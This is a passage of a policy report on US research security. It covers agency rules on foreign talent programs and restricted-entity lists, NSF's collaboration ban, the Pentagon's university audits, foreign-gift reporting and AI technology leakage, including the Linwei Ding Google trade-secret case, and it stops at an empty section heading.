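First, the researcher receives something of value from a foreign government or from an organization based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country. This can be money, free travel, an honorific title or a promise of future pay.

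Second, the researcher does or accepts at least one of the following in return:

- transferring US-owned or federally funded research without authorization
- having to recruit other researchers or trainees to the program
- taking a foreign post, or opening a laboratory or company abroad, in violation of a federal grant's terms
- being unable to leave except in extraordinary circumstances
- doing work that substantially overlaps with a federal grant or limits the researcher's capacity to carry it out
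- having to win money from the foreign government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as the recipient
- having to leave the US employer or funder out of a paper's acknowledgments, against their rules
- having to hide the arrangement from the employer or funder
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the grant's terms

Third, the sponsor is China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organization based in one of them. A sponsor based elsewhere counts only if the Defense Department has listed the institution or program.

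Now suppose a university in Hangzhou offers the chemist 400,000 yuan and the title of distinguished professor for two months' work each summer. The contract requires the chemist to recruit one young researcher a year to the same program. Either side can end the contract with 60 days' notice, and papers must credit both universities. The chemist tells the American university everything, and the university approves the arrangement.

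The program is still malign because the chemist is paid, the sponsor is in China and the contract has a recruitment clause. That clause meets one of the nine conditions, and one is enough, even if the arrangement is open.

If the Hangzhou university deleted the clause, the program would probably pass, provided the summer work did not overlap with the grant or break its terms. The same contract from a university in Munich would pass even with the clause, unless the Defense Department had listed that university or program. Several conditions depend on the terms of the federal grant, so the same contract can be malign alongside one grant but not another.

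Agencies may never see the contract. Defense Department reviewers look for "indicators" in disclosures, résumés, university websites, social media posts and the acknowledgments of papers. These indicators can show that someone belongs to a program, but not necessarily what the person agreed to.

### How four agencies reach a decision

The agencies ask for similar information but use it differently.

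| | Defense Department | Energy Department | NSF (pilot process) | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When officials review | After choosing a proposal for possible funding | Before choosing, and again if the project changes | When a proposal in a pilot field is close to funding | When someone reports or suspects a problem |
| Main factors | Talent programs, foreign money, patents, ties to listed organizations | The same four, weighed against the technology | Current posts at listed organizations, omissions, national security uses | Talent programs, foreign money, ties to foreign institutions |
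| Look-back period | Five years | No fixed limit, but dates affect the weight | Current posts only | No fixed limit in GAO's account |
| Possible conditions | The program decides case by case | Certifications, extra reports, special terms, removing a person | Extra training or reports, travel limits, giving up foreign money, removing a person | Public disclosure, a new research plan, giving up a financial interest |
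| Appeal | To an Under Secretary | To the Deputy Secretary, if officials remove a person | No separate process yet | Available; for a terminated grant, to a departmental board |

All four agencies must refuse to fund someone in a malign talent program. The Defense Department also may not fund joint research with organizations on certain government lists. Otherwise, it refuses a proposal only when officials cannot reduce the risk enough, according to department slides published by the National Academies.

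The Energy Department's approach is more flexible. Its officials first rate the sensitivity of the technology in a funding notice, then look at the applicants. In *Department of Energy Research, Technology, and Economic Security Framework for Financial Assistance*, Turk (2024), then deputy secretary, acknowledged that before 2019 the government had encouraged some collaborations it now considers risky. Officials therefore consider when a tie began and ended, whether it was part of a pattern, and when the foreign partner was added to a government list. They often ask an applicant to confirm that an old relationship is over.

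The department may also use classified sources. It tries to tell applicants why it wants more information, but only "to the extent practicable", so a researcher might have to answer a concern without knowing where it came from.

Under Turk's framework, foreign birth and citizenship are not risk factors in themselves. The Energy Department's rules for its own laboratories are very different. A Canadian born in Shanghai could lead a university project with department money without extra scrutiny over birthplace, but then need a country-of-risk review to visit Berkeley Lab and discuss the results. One reason for the difference is that the CHIPS Act forbids agencies to discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin in their research security work.

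NSF began testing its review process, TRUST, on quantum research proposals in fiscal 2025. Staff check whether applicants currently hold posts at listed organizations and whether they left anything out of their disclosures. A team then considers whether the research could have national security uses. Zhang (2024) reports in *Getting to 'Yes'* that Rebecca Keiser, NSF's head of research security, wanted to "get to 'yes'" because researchers NSF turned down might look for money elsewhere.

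NSF advised Congress against making a list of sensitive research areas. It argued, based on advice from JASON, that a list could restrict too much research while missing less obvious risks. The Energy Department has such a list, the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which gives researchers a rough idea of what to expect. NSF's case-by-case judgment is harder to predict, and Keiser was nervous about extending it to an agency that receives more than 43,000 proposals a year.

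Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science adviser, pointed out another weakness. Applicants could leave sensitive uses out of their proposals, and those uses might then appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that NSF moved in July 2026 from case-by-case approval toward a ban on work with restricted organizations. Research groups were still pressing the agency to revise its security policies in December, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026).

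A scientist with grants from several agencies could face different conditions from each. Keiser called that "just not okay", but worried that a common approach would adopt the lowest standard.

### One applicant under the Defense Department matrix

The Defense Department has updated its decision matrix every year since 2023. The current version came out on March 9, 2026, and took effect within 60 days, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). The matrix also covers most national laboratory scientists who apply for the department's money, because it applies to federally funded research centers that contractors run.

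Suppose an engineer at an American university applies in October 2026 for a grant to study heat-resistant alloys. The engineer held an unpaid visiting professorship at a Chinese university until June 2022 and published a paper with a scientist there in 2023. The Chinese university is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, one of 13 restricted-party lists in the matrix. These government lists name organizations with which some or all dealings are limited. Nobody in China would take part in the new project.

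The engineer passes the check on talent programs. The visiting title might count as something of value, but the appointment letter contained none of the nine conditions. Reviewers also check whether recent co-authors belong to malign programs, which the engineer may have no way of knowing. In this example, the co-author does not belong to one.

The engineer has received no money from China in the past five years and has no patents, so the second and third factors raise no concern.

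The fourth factor, ties to listed organizations, raises two concerns. The matrix counts unpaid and visiting posts as affiliations, and this post ended less than five years ago. The 2023 paper is also recent enough to count. The program must therefore impose a condition before it funds the project. It might ask for written confirmation that the post has ended, or for regular reports on new foreign ties. Under the department's guidance, co-authorship alone is not a reason to reject a proposal.

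Changing one fact can change the result:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The engineer left in 2020 and published the paper that year | No condition needed |
| The Chinese university is not on any of the lists | No condition needed |
| The university joined a list only after the engineer left | Condition still required |
| The university paid the engineer in 2022 | Condition required, probably on a second ground |
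| The engineer still works there | Possibly barred, because the grant would fund a listed university's employee |
| The Chinese co-author joins the new project | Barred without a waiver |

The rule in the third row is the hardest to defend. The department uses the lists as they stand on the review date, so a researcher's past post can lead to a condition even if the university was not listed at the time. The Energy Department at least considers when the university was listed.

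NSF's first criterion would not cover the engineer, because the post has expired. NIH would probably not open a review unless someone raised a concern. But leaving the post off the form could have caused trouble at any of the four agencies.

### How many proposals agencies flag or refuse

There is no public count of the proposals that agencies have flagged, approved with conditions or refused. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Lisa Nichols of the University of Notre Dame said the Defense Department seemed to track reviews and rejections, and asked it to publish the numbers. Jason Day, a department official, agreed that releasing more information about the reviews could help. According to Defence Connect's *US Department of War moves to protect research, prevent foreign influence*, the department has since announced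 a central repository for the reviews, which should make the cases easier to count.

Keiser said that when NSF program officers contact her office with a concern, "the vast majority of the time" it turns out to be harmless or easy to fix with more disclosure. Her estimate is rough and covers only informal questions from staff, which most proposals never lead to.

NIH has the best data, though it counts allegations rather than proposals. GAO reports that NIH received 657 allegations of improper foreign influence between 2017 and 2024, 570 of them involving China. Allegations peaked in 2019.

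Most of the scientists in these cases were Asian. GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation. If NIH had opened cases against Asian scientists on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those cases should have ended that way. The finding is therefore some evidence against bias in how NIH chose its cases, though NIH itself decided which violations were serious. The other agencies could not supply comparable data. GAO recommended that all five agencies it studied, including NASA, test whether their safeguards prevent discrimination. The Energy Department disagreed, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination.

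Even a full count of refusals would not show how much theft the system prevents, because a refusal might stop a theft or only an honest project. Stephen Welby of the Georgia Tech Research Institute told the workshop that effectiveness is the hardest thing to measure because "you'll only know when you fail." FBI official Alexander Angert said the bureau struggles to collect data on theft of fundamental research. He also said China and other competitors had hidden government sources of funding, which honest American applicants might then fail to disclose.

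Agencies can also act long after they award a grant. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, over claims that they had not sufficiently disclosed foreign funding, according to *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026).

Appeals can be difficult for individual researchers because the university, as the grant recipient, usually handles the case. People GAO interviewed said universities may put their relationship with the agency ahead of defending an employee.

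### Short-term researchers and the Digital Science study

Disclosure rules focus on the people who lead or shape a project, so a visiting scholar who spends a year in the research group may never fill in a disclosure form.

In October 2026, the research technology company Digital Science drew attention to this gap with *Research Security in U.S. Federally Funded Science*, a report by Xueying Han, its head of research analytics. Han used the company's Dimensions database to examine more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal support. About 1.9 million of the authors gave an American affiliation. She compared authors' affiliations with lists of restricted organizations issued by the United States and allied governments.

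Of the researchers with ties to both a restricted organization and an American institution, 48.2 percent held the American affiliation for 24 months or less. Han counted 14,549 people with such short-term affiliations. If these are the same people, about 30,200 researchers had both kinds of tie, or 1.6 percent of the 1.9 million.

Han also found that about 2 percent of researchers had both affiliations in the same year, which fits with that percentage. She describes the overall exposure as modest and declining. The share of federally supported papers with an author from a restricted organization fell by 30 percent between 2018 and 2025.

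According to Han, the gap exists because visiting researchers usually list their American host as their affiliation, so their earlier ties may not show up. She recommends that universities screen all researchers consistently, decide which projects are sensitive and, where justified, require a waiting period after someone leaves a restricted organization. These measures would cover people whom the grant forms miss, but a waiting period could keep out new PhDs, who often cannot wait a year for a job.

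The figures are weaker evidence of risk than they may appear. Short stays are normal for visiting scholars and postdocs, and the company's announcement does not give the share of short stays among foreign researchers without restricted ties. If that share is also about half, 48.2 percent is not unusual. Publication records also give only a rough estimate of how long someone held a job. Someone who worked in Ohio for four years but published only in the last two could look like a short-term visitor.

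COGR, an association of research universities, has raised similar concerns about congressional reports that rely on co-authored papers. Two names on a paper do not show how closely the researchers worked together, or even that they collaborated meaningfully. Papers also appear long after the research, so a listed affiliation may not be where the author worked at the time. A tie to a restricted university also does not show that anyone took anything. Large universities employ thousands of people, most of whom may have nothing to do with the work that got the institution listed.

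Digital Science profits from concern about these ties. It sells a screening product, Dimensions Research Security, and tells federal agencies in its marketing that "the threat is real and the stakes are high" (Dimensions). It also advertises that a House committee used its data for a report on American research links with China's defense industry. The recommendation to screen every researcher could bring the company customers. The finding that exposure is small and falling is somewhat more credible because it does not help sales.

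### Fewer people to enforce the rules

More disclosures require more people to read them, but some agencies have lost staff. Keiser told a House subcommittee in 2025 that NSF's research security office had eight people before the Trump administration took office and had since lost nearly half of them, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Research Security Office Working to Rebuild After Staff Losses*. That would leave four or five people, and the CHIPS Act requires a chief and four full-time staff, as AIP reported. NSF requested $10 million for research security in fiscal 2026, down from $13.5 million two years earlier (NSF). The whole agency had about 1,300 employees in February 2026, 35 percent fewer than a year before, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations* (2026).

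Agency officials at the 2025 hearing said research security was as high a priority as it had been under President Biden. The Energy Department's review office grew from three people in May 2023 to 17 in August 2025, and the DOE Office of Inspector General judged that the review office had enough resources and authority. But the review office took two years to finish its handbook and had no written agreement with the department's intelligence office on how to divide the work.

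The review office also only gives advice. The offices that award the grants make the decisions, then monitor and enforce any conditions. FAS's *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* found that the department's grants management staff had shrunk by 47 percent in about a year and a half. Even if researchers promise to report every new foreign tie, these offices may therefore have few people left to read the reports.

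Penalties are also unsettled. In December 2020 GAO asked the Defense and Energy departments to write down how they would deal with people who fail to disclose required information. Both agreed, but neither had fully done so by August 2025.

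## Bans on research partners and foreign-funding reports at universities

Agencies reviewing disclosures judge one researcher and one project at a time. Two large funders of university science are moving to a simpler rule that bars joint research with organizations on certain government lists, regardless of the American researcher or the subject. The Defense Department adopted such a rule in fiscal 2026, and NSF plans to follow in fiscal 2027. Universities must also report large foreign gifts and contracts, but a judge has blocked the Education Department's attempt to make them name the donors.

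### How the lists differ

The government has several blacklists of foreign research partners rather than a single one. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* counts twelve lists that NSF's planned rule draws on and tells faculty to ask the institute's staff for help with them. The University of California, San Francisco reminds its researchers that the lists come from different laws with different purposes.

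| List | Kept by | Main reason for listing | Ordinary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1286 list | Defense Department | Conduct that could lead to misuse of US-funded research | No Defense Department money for joint fundamental research |
| Section 1260H list | Defense Department | A Chinese company's ties to the military | Limits on defense contracts |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Activity against US security or foreign policy interests | License needed to send it controlled goods or technology |
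| Sanctions lists | Treasury Department | Terrorism, weapons programs and other grounds | Frozen assets and a ban on most dealings |
| Covered List | Federal Communications Commission | Telecommunications equipment that threatens security | No approval for new equipment |
| Forced labor list | Department of Homeland Security | Use of forced labor from Xinjiang | Ban on imports |

The section 1286 list matters most to universities because it names academic and research institutions. Congress created it through the 2019 defense act, as later amended. The Defense Department can list an institution without showing that it stole anything from an American laboratory. The grounds for listing include a history of espionage or improper technology transfer, operating under military direction, recruiting people to pass on knowledge for military use, and hiding defense links.

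The July 2026 edition of the 1286 list names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to the Department of War. The University of Illinois counted more than 25 additions, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs over 100 research institutes. A year earlier, the department had added only parts of the academy, such as its Institute of Physics, according to UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list*. If agencies read the new entry as covering every institute, it could affect more research than all the other additions combined.

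A committee of officials from several departments can add an organization to the Entity List by majority vote if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the organization has acted, or might act, against US interests. Removing an organization requires a unanimous vote. A listing restricts what Americans may send to the organization, but does not by itself stop them from writing a paper on fundamental research with its staff.

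On June 8, 2026, the Defense Department added 65 names, counting subsidiaries, to the section 1260H list of companies and removed 10, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The additions included the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The department may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies after June 30, 2026, and a ban on indirect contracting follows a year later (The Next Web, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*).

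Even these contracting rules affect university laboratories. Michigan State University tells researchers who have Defense Department money, or plan to apply for it, to stop using equipment and services from listed companies. A robotics group that built its experiments around a Unitree robot may have to buy a robot from another manufacturer and redo some of its work.

### What NSF plans to prohibit

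NSF announced its ban on July 8, 2026, in a letter to researchers titled *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Its pilot reviews let officials attach conditions to risky projects, but the agency said no conditions would be sufficient for partners on the lists. Its stated reason was that the government had already found these organizations' behavior serious enough to restrict them.

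The letter describes two kinds of ban. The first prohibits using NSF money for work whose purpose is to collaborate on research with a listed organization or its employees. It also prohibits a project's senior and key personnel from collaborating with them on research that the award funds.

Under the second ban, senior and key personnel on the American side may not hold a position at a listed organization or accept research support from one while the award lasts, even for unrelated work.

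When they apply for NSF funding, the researchers and a university official must certify that they comply. The university must then find and deal with any prohibited activity before it spends the money.

Suppose an American chemist leads an NSF project on solar cells and has a longtime colleague at Shanghai's Fudan University, which was added to the section 1286 list in July 2026.

| What the chemist wants to do | Result under NSF's plan |
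|---|---|
| Have the Fudan colleague grow crystals for the NSF project | Barred |
| Write a paper with the colleague on work that NSF does not fund | Not barred by the letter |
| Accept an unpaid visiting professorship at Fudan | Barred during the award |
| Take Fudan's money for a separate project | Barred during the award |
| Hire a Fudan graduate who has left the university | Not barred by the letter |
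| Work with a chemist at an unlisted Chinese university | Not barred by the letter |

The fourth and fifth rows show how the ban differs from the Defense Department's risk matrix. The matrix can require conditions because of a position that ended years ago, but it lets officials weigh many such past ties. NSF's letter concerns current positions, support and collaborations, and would leave officials no discretion over them.

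Because NSF included the section 1260H list, the ban also covers research with companies. A computer scientist could not use an NSF grant for a joint project with AI researchers at Alibaba or Baidu, whether the project was about new chips or about translating endangered languages.

NSF said it was copying the Defense Department's approach to make the rules consistent and reduce paperwork. That helps scientists with grants from both agencies. The plan's weakness is that officials drew up most of the lists for other purposes. For example, a company that used forced labor in a textile factory may deserve its import ban, but the listing is not evidence that it would misuse a joint study of earthquakes.

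The Chinese government newspaper Science and Technology Daily objects to the ban in *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026). American research organizations share part of this objection, and McKenzie reported that they warned in December that the restrictions could complicate compliance and discourage partnerships that benefit the United States.

### Whether the ban covers nearly all Chinese institutions

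News reports differed on how broad the ban was. The Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) quotes an article that described a ban on work with "nearly all Chinese research institutions" and said the lists included hundreds of leading Chinese institutions. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) referred to many Chinese companies and "some Chinese universities".

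NSF's letter does not directly support either description, because it gives no count and refers readers to an appendix of lists. To get a total, readers have to combine those lists, which overlap, use different names for the same institution, and sometimes include a laboratory but not its university.

"Some" is closer if we count institutions. China has more than 1,200 universities that grant bachelor's degrees, so the 130 entries on the section 1286 list would be about a tenth of them even if all were Chinese universities, though the Entity List adds others. The broader description is more reasonable as a measure of research share, because the listed institutions include many of the largest and most productive.

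The description in NSF's letter was too broad when it was published but had become more accurate by the end of July. On July 14, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang, five of China's best-known universities, did not appear on the lists under their own names. Nine days later, the Defense Department added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong University, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks.

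Tsinghua was not on the lists in mid-July, when Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had just left the University of California, Berkeley, to go there. An American with NSF money could therefore have worked with Yaghi in Beijing but not with a junior botanist at Sun Yat-sen University, which ifeng found on one of the lists.

### What counts as collaboration

NSF did not define "collaboration" in its July letter. The law firm Steptoe warned that the word might cover joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and projects involving many institutions, and possibly even buying research tools from a listed company. Steptoe also said in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) that it was unclear whether the ban would apply to existing awards.

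The uncertainty could cost universities money because of the certifications. Under the False Claims Act, a university that knowingly or recklessly makes a false certification to get federal money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Steptoe advises universities to have a central office review NSF applications instead of letting professors prepare them on their own. The firm earns fees from this kind of work, but a university that faces such penalties has good reason to forbid more than NSF does. RPI has already told its faculty not to assume that their usual publishing practices are still allowed.

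NSF addressed some of these concerns in a revised draft of its grant guidance, released on October 28. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and biomedical societies, the revision keeps the ban but ties it to named lists and uses statutory definitions. It also protects scientists' right to take part in international conferences and exchanges that share information openly and in both directions. The chemist in the example could therefore still present results at an open meeting in Shanghai.

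The ban will take effect with the final guidance, and NSF was taking comments on the draft until November 27. Fiscal 2027 ends on September 30, 2027.

NSF also removed several unrelated proposals, including one that would have made grants easier to cancel. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that the agency had received more than 3,200 comments. NSF had written the removed proposals to match a draft rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget and decided to wait until that rule was final.

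### Proposals for a government-wide ban

The White House draft would go further than NSF's ban because it applies to countries rather than listed institutions. It would stop researchers from spending federal grants on collaboration with a wide range of countries, according to *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026). An American seismologist can still work with an unlisted Chinese university under a list-based ban, but not under a country-based ban that covered China. Congress has barred the budget office from acting on the rule until December 11.

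Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* in May 2026. It would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with an organization on a government restricted list, so it would apply to the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health too. A Senate version has nearly the same core ban.

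Both the section 1286 and section 1260H lists began in annual defense bills. In 2025 the House added a harsher proposal of Moolenaar's, the SAFE Research Act, to its defense bill for fiscal 2026. It would have denied federal money to scientists for collaborations in the previous five years, including joint papers. Negotiators dropped it from the final act. The 2026 bill is easier to defend because it restricts what researchers do with a federal award rather than punishing them for work that was legal at the time.

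### The Pentagon's audits of 30 universities

The Defense Department has also begun checking existing partnerships. According to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, the department formally told 30 American universities and other academic institutions on August 17, 2026, to review their ties to institutions on the section 1286 list and to organizations associated with rebranded Confucius Institutes. Confucius Institutes were centers for Chinese language and culture, funded by the Chinese government. Most of those in the United States have closed, and critics say some reopened under other names.

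The Jerusalem Post reported that the department wanted a complete audit of each university's collaborations with these organizations and an assessment of whether the collaborations exposed sensitive or export-controlled research. Universities that did not comply risked losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026).

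The audits finished in October with more than 80 termination-related actions, an average of fewer than three per university. The actions show that the universities were willing to give up some partnerships under pressure, but they are weak evidence that those partnerships were dangerous. A termination-related action can be a letter announcing that an agreement will end, the closure of a dormant student exchange, or the end of an active research project. Some of the actions may have concerned language teaching.

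The department added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to the list less than four weeks before it sent the notices. A university could therefore have had to defend a partnership in August with an institution that was not on the list in June.

### The House committee's counts of papers

Much of the pressure for these bans came from the House China committee, whose Republican majority published two reports in 2025 on papers with Chinese co-authors. *Fox in the Henhouse* (September) dealt with research funded by the Defense Department, and *Containment Breach* (December) covered the Energy Department, including its national laboratories.

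The committee's investigators looked for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that credited the department's support and had at least one author at a Chinese institution. They then picked out those whose Chinese institutions belonged to what the committee calls China's defense research and industrial base.

| | Defense Department report | Energy Department report |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with Chinese co-authors | More than 1,400 | More than 4,300 |
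| Of these, with defense-linked institutions | About 800 | About half |

The committee valued the research behind the Defense Department papers at more than $2.5 billion. It argued that American taxpayers were helping China's military, and that officials had let this happen by treating any unclassified, uncontrolled research as safe to share.

Universities reply that this research is meant to be published. In response to a similar committee report in 2024, the University of California, Berkeley, said its researchers only do work whose results they share openly with the world. On this view, a ban on co-authors protects little, because an engineer at a Chinese missile institute can download the paper regardless of who wrote it.

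That is a strong reply about results, but it does not address Anna Puglisi's concern about the unpublished data and know-how partners can pick up. However, the Americans also learn from their partners. If the Chinese group grew the crystals and the Americans measured them, the Americans may have learned more than they gave away.

The 5,700 papers in the committee's two reports would be about 1 percent of federally supported papers in an average two-year period, and those involving defense-linked institutions about 0.5 percent. These estimates use Digital Science's study of federally supported research, which covered more than 3 million papers over ten years, or about 600,000 every two years. The shares within the two departments' own research must be higher, since the 600,000 papers include work funded by every other agency.

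Very large experiments can inflate the Energy Department's count. The two biggest experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, each publish about 100 papers a year, with thousands of authors from dozens of countries. Chinese institutions belong to both experiments, and the Energy Department funds many of the Americans, so an American and a Chinese physicist can appear on hundreds of the same papers without having met.

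The $2.5 billion did not go to China, and if the total includes the full value of each award, it overstates the funding for joint work. For example, a $5 million award that led to 40 papers, one of them with a Chinese co-author, would add the full $5 million.

"Defense-linked" can include both weapons institutes and large, mostly civilian universities. A count would measure the danger much better if it separated the two and showed which papers dealt with technologies on the Energy Department's risk matrix.

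The counts show that both departments routinely paid for research done with institutions that other parts of the government had flagged. Some of those partnerships probably deserved a closer look than they got. The counts do not show that the partnerships were illegal, or that any secret or unpublished technology reached China's military.

### Foreign gifts and contracts

Section 117, added to the Higher Education Act in 1986, requires colleges and universities to report to the Education Department twice a year on gifts from and contracts with any foreign source that are worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year, alone or combined. This covers gifts such as a Saudi donor's scholarship fund and contracts such as a South Korean company's payment for battery research.

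The statute makes these reports public records, but for most gifts and contracts it requires only total amounts by country or foreign government. The Education Department planned to release the names of all foreign sources from earlier reports in mid-July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Reminder* (2026), but then agreed to wait until July 29. It said it would name only 92 foreign funders on government watch lists in the meantime. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reported that the State Department was cracking down on universities that took such money.

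On November 13, a judge blocked the Education Department's effort to have universities disclose their foreign donors' names (Zuloaga, 2026, *Columbia reviews federal call to ‘safeguard’ research from ‘foreign interference’*).

The reports would be more useful if they named the funders. Without names, outsiders cannot tell whether a total of $3 million from China is tuition paid by a scholarship agency or a research contract with a missile manufacturer. But a foreign company may not want competitors to learn what it is testing at an American university, and a donor from an authoritarian country may have reasons to stay anonymous. Publishing only the names on watch lists, as the department planned for July 15, would avoid much of this harm and still expose the funders that worry officials most.

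Four days after the ruling, on November 17, the Education and State Departments sent a joint letter to college presidents and governing boards. The departments asked universities to exercise "heightened vigilance" and protect federally funded research from foreign interference and exploitation. Columbia University told its student newspaper that it was reviewing the letter.

Even if reports gave full names, Section 117 would still miss some of the arrangements described earlier. It covers money paid to the institution, but Charles Lieber's contract with the university in Wuhan paid him personally, so Harvard could have reported every foreign gift correctly without knowing about that money. The law also does not cover national laboratories run by private companies, such as Sandia, so the Energy Department has to rely on its own rules to find foreign money there.

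## Foreign researchers and access to advanced AI

Most of the rules described so far apply to researchers who take federal money or use federal property. But private companies build most of the strongest AI models, largely with their own money, and decide which employees can access them. The government also wants the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to support a national AI program, and senators have asked the Energy Department to keep Chinese citizens out of the laboratories. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, but it withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

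### What could leak, and how

| What could leak | What the recipient gains | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | The finished model, to run or modify | Theft by an insider or a hacker, unless the developer publishes them |
| Training methods | A cheaper way to build similar models | Publication, or hiring for methods kept secret |
| Chip and data center designs | A shortcut to similar hardware, which still has to be manufactured | Theft |
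| Data | Better training material | Theft of private data, or copying a model's answers through a public service |
| Staff know-how | Judgment about what works and what has already failed | Hiring |

Someone who copies a model's weights does not have to repeat the training, though running a large model still takes many advanced chips. Few employees need to handle the weights directly, and the files are very large, so a company has a fair chance of noticing if someone copies them.

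Training methods have mostly spread openly. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Six of them were born outside the United States, according to *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025). Companies now keep more of their methods secret, so a rival is more likely to get them by hiring someone who knows them. Kraus reports that some top researchers have received pay packages worth more than $100 million.

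Distillation is a way of copying a model through a public service. A developer sends an American model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer does not get the weights, but its model gains some of the original's abilities. Distillation requires only customer accounts and no help from anyone inside the company.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, which researchers can use to train new models and plan experiments. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also directs the Secretary of Energy to use the program to develop AI for national security missions, including with private companies.

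The executive order calls for the highest standards of vetting for outside users and collaborators, who must also follow classification, privacy and export control rules. It does not exclude any nationality, and the department does not appear to have published separate nationality rules for the platform.

If the ordinary access rules apply, a Chinese chemist with a user agreement at one of the science facilities would be exempt from the Risk Matrix, the department's table of restricted research areas. That exemption is better suited to an ordinary experiment than to a platform meant to give outsiders access to the government's data and models, so the department has good reason to set stricter terms for the platform.

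In January 2026, eleven senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese citizens from the laboratories altogether. They argued that Chinese access was undermining the Genesis Mission, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They doubted that vetting could solve the problem, partly because China increasingly hides its citizens' ties to the Communist Party.

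There is no public count of how many Chinese nationals with laboratory access work on AI, and none of the laboratory prosecutions described earlier involved AI research. The strongest point in the senators' favor is that the Genesis Mission could give people the department approved for ordinary science access to more sensitive data.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft of AI technology happened at a company, Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined it as a software engineer in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from its network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

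The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. Some were chip designs meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights.

The thefts began while a Chinese startup was recruiting Ding as its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a talent program run by the Shanghai city government. In his application, which the US Department of Justice quoted, he promised to help China reach the "international level" in computing infrastructure. That December he downloaded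 the stolen files to his personal computer, less than two weeks before he resigned.

According to the original March 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work when he was in China.

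In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*).

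Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but upheld the others. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried a maximum of 10 years. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

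In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Beijing startup investor MiraclePlus and three businesses connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

The Senate intelligence bill's wider definition of economic espionage could have changed the result of the trial. Prosecutors would have needed to show only that Ding meant to benefit Zhisuan, so proof of his own ambitions would have been enough.

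A ban on Chinese employees would have kept Ding out of Google, but a background check at hiring probably would not have, because he worked there for three years before he began copying files. Google's best chance to catch him was to notice the uploads, which crossed its own network for about 11 months.

### The June 2026 license requirement

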